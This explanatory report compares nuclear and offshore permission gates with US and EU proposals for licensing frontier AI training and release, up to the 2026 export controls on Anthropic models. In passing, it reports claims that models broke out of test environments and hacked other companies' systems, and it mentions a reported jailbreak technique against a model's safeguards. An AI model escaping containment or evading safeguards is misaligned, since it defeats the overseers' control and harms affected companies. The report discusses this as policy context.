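# Applying hazardous-industry permission gates to AI training runs and deployment

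## How do permission gates work in nuclear and offshore regulation?

A permission gate is a point that an activity may not pass until a regulator, or someone the regulator recognises, has agreed. Governments reserve these gates for a fairly small group of industries in which one accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power and offshore oil and gas. A system of regulation built from these gates is called a permissioning regime. It forbids the hazardous activity by default, and an operator must earn permission to proceed, usually stage by stage. Several proposals would put frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, under similar gates. These proposals borrow much of their vocabulary from nuclear and offshore regulation, where the terms have fairly exact meanings.

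Most safety law lets companies act without asking permission first. A factory owner may install a machine without approval, but has a general duty to keep its risks low, and deals with the state when an inspector visits or after a serious injury. Nuclear operators have general duties too. According to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Health and Safety at Work Act applies on every nuclear site, and a director whose neglect leads to an offence can be prosecuted. Permissioning adds a further requirement. Instead of leaving the state to find faults, it makes the operator produce evidence at each gate and wait for the regulator's agreement before proceeding.

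That evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### A reactor, from drawings to power

A reactor vendor can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to examine a design before anyone has chosen a site for it. Exley (2024), a head of design assessment at ONR, lists this Generic Design Assessment as voluntary, and licensing and everything after it as formal. The full assessment has three steps of increasing detail, and a design that passes receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, generally valid for ten years. Vendors have a reason to volunteer because ONR will not license a power station whose design falls short. ONR's guide ranks the routes into licensing by commercial risk, from "lowest" for a vendor with a completed assessment to "very high" for one that leaves the design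 review until licensing has begun. An applicant who proposes no early design review at all cannot enter licensing.

The compulsory step is the site licence, which the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires before anyone may use a site to install or operate a reactor. The applicant sends ONR's Chief Nuclear Inspector a dossier containing a description of the installation, a report justifying the site, a map of its boundary, proof of control over the land, an account of the organisation and its staff, plans for emergencies, waste and decommissioning, and the safety case as developed so far. Specialist inspectors assess the dossier and write a recommendation, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector decides. If there are shortfalls, the applicant gets a chance to fix them. If that fails, ONR sends a letter giving the reasons for rejection. ONR notes that there is no statutory right of appeal, but the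 applicant can ask for a review of the process, seek judicial review, or reapply later with a better dossier.

A regulator can refuse a licence for reasons other than engineering. In 2022, ONR withheld a licence for Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, over the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land at the site (ONR, 2024). The company settled both matters and received its licence in May 2024, but the licence did not permit it to start nuclear construction.

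From here on, ONR works through hold points, which are gates within a project where work stops until the operator shows that it has met stated conditions. The first is usually at the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. To pass it, the licensee submits a pre-construction safety report, which it did not need for the licence. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where a subsidiary of the energy company EDF is building two reactors, ONR (2017) gave this first consent in March 2017 and stressed that it did not cover all of the construction. The legal basis for this consent is condition 19 of the 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), which requires the licensee to divide construction into stages where appropriate. Where ONR so specifies, the licensee may not begin construction or move to the next stage without ONR's consent. ONR can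 also order a halt partway through a stage.

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), guidance for its own inspectors, acknowledges that construction, years before any uranium arrives, may pose no immediate nuclear hazard, but gives two reasons to require permission for it. The first is to stop the licensee from closing off safer options too early. The second is to prevent what the guidance calls "reverse risk" arguments. For example, a licensee might argue that a wall is thinner than it should be, but that replacing it now would cost more than the extra safety is worth. British law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which involves weighing cost against benefit, so work already done can change what the law requires. An early gate lets the regulator assess the wall before it is built, when making it thicker costs less.

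The two reactors at Hinkley Point C also show how much the scrutiny at a gate can vary. Each has a pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. The first vessel weighs 500 tonnes and was the first of its kind installed in Britain for more than thirty years. ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes how inspectors examined the vessel's structural integrity, the readiness of the site and the team, and the company's installation procedures. ONR then used what it calls a primary power, which is written into the licence conditions and which a licensee commits an offence by ignoring. Permission for the second vessel was much quicker and rested on a single readiness inspection. In ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026), its head of regulation for the project credits the quicker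 permission to confidence gained from the first installation. Lighter permissions normally rely on derived powers, which are hold points that the licensee's own procedures put under ONR's control. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but they work because ONR can use its primary powers if a licensee disregards them.

During commissioning, the next stage, the licensee starts up systems one at a time and checks that they behave as the designers assumed. ONR typically sets hold points around the arrival of nuclear fuel, which requires further safety reports, and around first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Before routine operation, the safety case must include the test results and every modification since construction began. If ONR refuses permission at this stage, a finished power station sits idle.

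ONR can modify or withdraw a consent after granting it, revoke the licence, or order the licensee to shut down any plant on the site. A plant shut down this way needs fresh consent to restart. Separate rules govern changes to a working plant.

ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) sets out a six-stage procedure. Inspectors confirm that the request needs a regulatory decision, set the scope of their assessment according to hazard, novelty and the operator's record, examine a sample of the evidence, propose a decision, submit it to internal challenge and tell the operator. The licensee remains responsible for safety throughout, including for anything the inspectors did not sample.

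### An offshore platform

The offshore sequence is shorter, and the UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* sets it out for Britain. For oil and gas, the Health and Safety Executive and the Secretary of State decide jointly as the "competent authority". Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* gives this authority's working name as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

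The operator of a planned production platform first sends the authority a design notification, early enough that the operator can still change the design in response to anything the authority raises within three months. The notification only has to include what an operator could reasonably be expected to know at that date. The authority must reply, either with comments or by stating that it has none, and the operator must take any comments into account in its safety case. The authority does not accept or refuse anything at this stage.

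The real gate is the safety case, which the authority must accept before the platform may operate. The operator must submit it at least six months before operation starts, unless the authority allows less. The case must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, chosen measures to control the risks, and built a management system that is audited by someone independent of it. The operator must also consider an outside verifier's reservations about the equipment on which safety depends. Under the regulations, operation starts with the first drilling from the platform that may release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes aboard by pipe. After that, the operator must thoroughly review the case at least every five years, and sooner if the authority directs it to. Before dismantling a fixed platform,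 the operator must have a revised case accepted.

The same regulations contain a weaker kind of gate. The well operator must notify the authority 21 days before most work on a well, and may then begin unless the authority objects. A safety case, by contrast, needs the authority's explicit acceptance. With the design notification, on which the authority may comment, the regulations contain three levels of control. Someone who calls for "pre-approval" of AI models could mean any of them.

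Australia requires permission at an earlier stage. Nobody may construct, install, operate, modify or decommission a facility without a safety case in force for that stage, according to *OPGGS Regulations*, a web page by the national offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA. Operators may then carry out only the activities the accepted case covers, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management*. NOPSEMA's *What is a safety case* explains that the regulator can also require independent validation of a proposed facility, in which case it cannot accept the safety case until it receives adequate validation. The Australian Government (2024) has since added a design notification scheme and a requirement that prospective operators show they can run a facility. Both additions make scrutiny happen earlier, when plans are easier to change.

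### The parts of a gate

Every full gate in these two industries has six parts: a trigger, a defined object, a submission, a criterion, a decision-maker, and a power to refuse or revoke. For the first Hinkley Point C vessel, the trigger was its installation in the reactor building, and the object was that one vessel. The company submitted its safety justification and its plans for the lift. The criterion was whether the company had shown that it could install the vessel with due regard for nuclear safety. ONR made the decision and could have withheld its consent.

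A permission gate is weaker without a precise trigger, a defined object or a power to refuse. If the trigger is vague, an operator can claim that the regulated activity has not started yet, which is presumably why the lawyers chose first concrete and first petroleum. If the object is undefined, the regulator may approve one thing and the operator run another, so the Australian rule confines operators to the activities in the accepted case. If the regulator cannot refuse, as with the British design notification, it is only giving advice. That advice can be valuable, but a determined operator can ignore it until the next gate.

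### Conditions that help the gates work

Nuclear construction is slow enough that a review lasting some months is a tolerable delay. At Hinkley Point C, more than nine years passed between the first concrete and the permission for the second reactor vessel. The slow pace also lets the regulator learn from one unit before it reviews the next, as it did with the vessels.

A permission gate seems to require a single object that an inspector can find, though offshore law suggests that the object can move. A nuclear site is fixed, and an applicant for a licence needs control of the land for the site's whole life, which for a power reactor can mean several hundred years including decommissioning. ONR also wants a map that leaves no doubt about the boundary. Drilling rigs move around, but British regulations forbid the owner to bring one into position for work without an accepted safety case for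 that rig.

Engineers also understand the physics well enough to make predictions. A nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of conditions and accidents it is designed to withstand, and the regulator judges its safety against this. ONR's definition of commissioning depends on the design basis because it involves verifying that systems conform to "design assumptions", and a test can only confirm assumptions that someone could write down beforehand. Loading fuel is also a natural trigger for a permission gate, because a reactor cannot melt down without fuel.

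Finally, a nuclear licence makes one named company responsible for the site. The company cannot transfer the licence, and it must show that it, rather than its parent or shareholders, is the "controlling mind" there.

### How a developer makes and releases a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. The weights come from a training run, which has two parts.

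In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, code and often images. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve later ones. For the largest models, this can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, written in FLOP. The software also saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Engineers can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, and can test it much as they would a finished model.

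A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so the developer makes it useful through post-training. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of current models' skill at programming and long tasks comes from this stage, so a pretraining checkpoint can be a poor guide to the final product. Developers can also make several quite different models from one pretrained base.

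A developer's staff often start using a model well before customers do, to write code, analyse data or run experiments, sometimes with access to the company's own systems. This internal deployment may continue for months or never lead to a release. Public release tends to come in steps, first to selected outside testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone, while the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

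Starting pretraining is like pouring first concrete for a nuclear reactor in that the developer is about to commit a great deal of money and nobody outside the project is in danger yet. This similarity matters for the case for early gates. Other stages correspond less closely.

| Industrial stage | Nearest AI stage | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Design assessment or design notification | Plan for the training run | Poor: the plan fixes data and compute, but not what the model will be able to do |
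| Site licence | Licence for the developer | Partial: a company can hold it, but the model has no single site |
| Construction hold points | Start of pretraining, then checkpoints | Partial: staff can test a checkpoint, but later training changes the model |
| Commissioning | Post-training and pre-release tests | Poor: post-training is still building the model, and the tests have few design predictions to confirm |
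| First criticality or first petroleum | Internal deployment | Partial: real use begins here, but no physical event marks the moment |
| Operation | Public release | Partial for a hosted model; poor for published weights, which nobody can shut down |

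## Which AI licensing proposals exist, and which stages would they gate?

Congress has not enacted a licensing law for frontier models, but people have been proposing one since 2023. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May of that year, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also called for safety standards and independent audits.

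Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had asked another Senate committee for a licensing regime a few weeks earlier, in testimony quoted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). He wanted controls on the models companies build, the computing power they use, and the finished models they publish for anyone to download. He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees of security before deployment. Altman did not specify in his answer whether the licence would belong to a company, a training run or a finished model.

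Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a short framework for legislation that September. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. These conditions applied to the developer, somewhat like those of a nuclear site licence, and the framework did not describe a separate approval for each model.

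Licensing had public support at the time. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents backed a regulator that would pre-approve certain AI systems, and an April 2023 poll in which 70 percent did. Official support then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's early advocacy of licensing with a later federal government that opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2026 the administration changed its position and began approving releases without a licensing statute.

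### From a licence to a sequence of gates

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguished two licences. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely. To get the licence, the developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, and to keep it, the developer would have to continue meeting them. They compared this with the rules for selling drugs. A development licence would apply earlier, when the model is being made, and could require the developer to protect the weights from theft and adopt organisational practices that reduce risk.

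One reason to regulate development as well as release is that a model can be stolen. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A deployment licence does nothing about a model that leaks before deployment. Another reason, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, is that a developer may keep a model for internal use and sell only what it produces, so a regulator who waits for a release would miss it.

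They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and weaker methods look inadequate, and that it might overburden the developers of 2023's models. They also listed stricter standards that frontier models might eventually need, including risk assessments before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. The standard on capability jumps reappeared in a congressional draft three years later.

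Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, turned the general idea into a procedure. Salvador's term for it is approval regulation, which bars a product until someone has carried out the required tests and a regulator has judged their results. The template is the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a type of aircraft. The gates come in this order:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above some large compute threshold enters the certification process.
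2. Before training, it needs a Training Authorization. The application covers the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and verification of the agreed safety and security measures.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis. The regulator lists, item by item, what the model must satisfy before anyone may legally deploy it, and the developer plans an experiment for each item.
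4. After training, the developer's experiments go ahead and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. If the model satisfies every item, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions for legal deployment, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

This order differs from nuclear practice, where a reactor's design basis supplies many of the criteria before construction begins. Here the parties settle the criteria during the training run, presumably because they learn what the model can do only as it develops. The first gate is therefore a decision about security, plans and estimates, and most of the judgement of safety comes at the last gate.

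Salvador supports the template with the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, across more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA knows what to test. Salvador's most urgent recommendations in *Certified Safe* include developing better methods of evaluating models and starting to specify what would make a model ready to deploy. So in 2024 the scheme called for a deployment criterion but had not settled on one. Salvador also names unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the developer's own company, as a major difficulty for enforcement.

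The same work recounts a piece of drug history that helps in reading all the later bills. In 1937, S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a toxic antifreeze compound, and more than 100 people died. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could go ahead. In 1962, after a second drug disaster, Congress extended the review period to 180 days and required the agency's positive approval. Two laws can therefore both require review before sale but differ on whether a product can be sold without the regulator's approval. When the regulator is slow or short of staff, that difference determines whether the company has to wait or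 the public is exposed to a product that hasn't been fully reviewed.

### Belfield's gradual route and ControlAI's three licences

Salvador's scheme would need a new statute and a regulator that was capable from the first day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government might build a similar scheme in steps, starting from duties that already existed or were in preparation. At first, developers would only have to tell the government that they planned a frontier training run. Later, the regulator would require a risk assessment beforehand. This might be a safety case covering expected capabilities, information security and testing plans, with feedback from outside assessors. "In time" the regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would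 block it unless the developer showed that the risks were low enough.

A gate at release would be introduced in similar steps. Developers would share the results of their own safety tests, then independent bodies would test the models too, and eventually the regulator would use those results to decide whether to authorise deployment. Besides approving or refusing deployment, the regulator could ask for further tests, stronger safeguards around the model, or more post-training on different data.

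Belfield would enforce the regime through the supply of chips. Governments could allow only companies that submit to the regime to accumulate the huge concentrations of advanced chips that frontier training needs, and auditors could watch the largest data centres for undeclared runs. The scheme assumes, as Belfield openly says, that progress will keep depending mainly on very large and visible amounts of computing. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the scheme.

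In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report the largest training runs. The order was one of Belfield's starting points, and its reporting requirement was the least demanding step in the proposal. Belfield claims that a government assessment would add little burden because companies already assess risk while planning a run. That seems plausible for notification and document sharing, but less so for preapproval, where thousands of expensive chips may sit idle while a company waits for an answer.

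ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed three licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024): a training licence for developers of models above set thresholds, a compute licence for operators of large data centres and cloud services, and an application licence for anyone who substantially extends a licensed model's capabilities in a new application. The compute licence would let the regulator hold the data centre or cloud operator responsible as well as the developer. The application licence would cover what others build on a model after its first developer has finished it, which most other schemes barely address.

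### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the bill's main provision would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests for advanced AI systems. The security company ObjectSecurity adds that a developer could not deploy a covered system without complying with the programme's obligations, and that violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. However, a developer could comply by submitting to the tests, without having to pass them. The bill left the decision on permanent federal oversight for later. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, and the programme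 would develop options for managing superintelligence that included "potential nationalization".

In mid-September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Kennedy, who had put the question to Altman in 2023, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill, or Senator Bernie Sanders's planned ban on superintelligence.

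Sanders's proposal is the most restrictive. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, combines that ban with permits for advanced AI work that falls short of superintelligence. Because a permit system assumes that some applicants will succeed, it needs a criterion that developers can meet. The ban also requires a definition of superintelligence that can be applied before superintelligence exists.

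*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer* on 4 December, compares three other bills with more detailed procedures. In all three, a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and what the developer has to wait for.

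The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and lightest of the proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others. A blog post called *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) puts the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute and defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties, which increase with the developer's size: model cards (published descriptions of each model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The government would also have emergency authority.

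These requirements do not amount to a licence, because a developer that has done its paperwork may train and release a model unless the government acts to stop it. Trahan published a revised version of the bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as adding a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. In July the bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace a patchwork of state laws, but the November version sets a federal floor that states may exceed. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

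The SAFE AI Act is the only bill in this group that would require a check before internal deployment, the stage that Anderljung and colleagues worried about and that Salvador expected to be hard to enforce. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

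The draft would also regulate the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. At an ordinary gate, the regulator approves or rejects one model, whereas a bound on growth applies continuously across all of a company's projects, and the developer can breach it without reaching any particular milestone. A bound on growth also requires either an agreed measure of capability or a decision to count inputs such as compute instead.

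In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies these measures by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to see this kind of evidence before any licensing began. The bill's weak point is its schedule. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait" at the current rate of progress.

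Of the three proposals, Hashim and colleagues call only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers or their models. Using private testers might let the regime grow faster than if the government had to hire its own. But private testers might also be lenient with developers who choose and pay them, a familiar problem with financial auditors.

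The three levels of control in British offshore law help to sort these bills. MONITOR resembles the platform safety case, which needs explicit acceptance. SAFE is closer to the well notification, which requires only that the regulator not object, though SAFE adds compulsory tests and standards. FRONTIER gives the developer the most freedom, since its audits and reports are general duties and its power to block is for emergencies. Hashim nevertheless ranks SAFE as the strongest of the three because it uses government testers, covers internal use and limits pace. That seems right if the main danger comes from what models do inside the companies that build them. Someone who worried mostly about public misuse might prefer MONITOR, under which the developer has to bear any delay at release.

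The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Schiff introduced MONITOR with one month left, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The sponsors will have to introduce their bills again in the next Congress, which Hashim says the Democrats will control. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican sponsor.

### Amodei's two plans

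The heads of AI companies have kept making proposals since Altman's testimony. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing for regulating frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing with it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the framework, under which developers would test their models, publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. California and New York already required some of this. The comparison with aircraft depends on somebody having the power to refuse approval, and Anthropic favoured a narrower power than the FAA has. A confidential draft bill that leaked in October would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths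 or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

By November Amodei wanted more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's
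- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

Amodei's plan includes a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures shifted the focus of his proposals from the finished model to the process that produces it, much as the SAFE AI Act does. He still opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

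Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards the other principles. Voluntary steps show that a practice is feasible, but a company that grants access can also withdraw it, which a statute would change. Amodei also revises Anthropic's position on state law. In June the company would have accepted a "surgical" override of state law, limited to the specific safety functions that a federal law covered. In November he wrote that a federal bill should primarily be a floor, and that complying with it should not shield a company from being sued.

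In the commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on both points but disputes a more basic assumption, that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe this but asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current practice at Anthropic is "woefully inadequate". If so, a law that made every developer behave like Anthropic would leave most of the danger in place. This matters for any permission gate because a regulator can only demand safety measures that somebody knows how to carry out. If nobody knows of adequate measures, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and the licensing regime would become the pause that Amodei rejects.

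### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to wait for approval at any stage. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, order developers to restrict or withdraw models, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties.

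European legislators require makers of some high-risk products that contain AI, such as certain medical devices, to get a certificate from an outside body before selling them. For general-purpose models, the legislators chose speed over prior approval and accepted that the Commission may discover a dangerous model only after people have begun to use it. If the developer has published the weights by then, an order to withdraw the model may be useless.

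### The proposals compared

In the table, a dash marks a stage with no known gate. The last column follows from each proposal's structure. A developer that gets no response from the government must stop if it needs permission, but may continue if the government only has a right to object. A deadline clause like the one in the 1938 drug law could reverse an entry in that column. Nearly every proposal includes some measure at release, but almost none would stop a developer from updating a model already in use.

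| Proposal | Before training | During training | Internal use | Release | Update | Who decides | Does silence count as consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence for the developer | — | — | Testing, as a licence condition | — | Independent oversight body | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Development licence | Development licence continues | Development licence continues | Deployment licence | New risk assessment, no gate | Government regulator | No |
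| Salvador (2024) | Training Authorization | Monitoring; parties agree requirements | Forbidden without certification | Deployment card | Continuing safety duties | Federal regulator | No |
| Belfield (2024), final stage | Preapproval of the run | Independent evaluations | — | Authorisation | — | Government regulator | No |
| ControlAI (2024) | Training and compute licences | — | — | Application licence | Application licence, if capabilities grow substantially | National regulator | No |
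| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | — | — | — | Developer must take part in federal tests | — | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | — | — | — | No gate; government can block | — | Commerce Department regulator | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Possible bounds on growth or inputs | Same bounds | Government tests | Government tests; Secretary can block | — | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Apparently yes, once the model meets the standards |
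| MONITOR Act (2026) | — | — | — | Approval | — | Commerce Department regulator, using private testers | No |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (2026) | Permit; superintelligence banned | Permit continues | — | — | — | Proposed Department of AI | No |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Government can block risky training | Speed limits; embedded evaluators | Wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Outside testing | — | Government, with outside evaluators | Apparently yes, outside the waiting period |
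| EU AI Act (2024) | Notification | — | — | Duties, no gate | — | European Commission, afterwards | Yes |

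## How did the US government come to approve model releases in 2026?

Congress has passed none of these bills, but by the summer of 2026 the executive branch was influencing when some models reached the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, traces this influence to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. White House officials argued for weeks over how to respond. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the administration scrapped it in May.

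### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

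In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The order places this period before the partners get access, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no deadline for officials to reply and leaves open what happens if they find a problem.

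Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws to restrict two models Anthropic had recently released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A letter to the company from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without an export licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

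Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had not previously used one against an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also concluded that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give Commerce authority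 over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It had heard only verbally about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

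The administration said that Amazon had reported a jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which had added cybersecurity safeguards in the meantime, began restoring access on 1 July.

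### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

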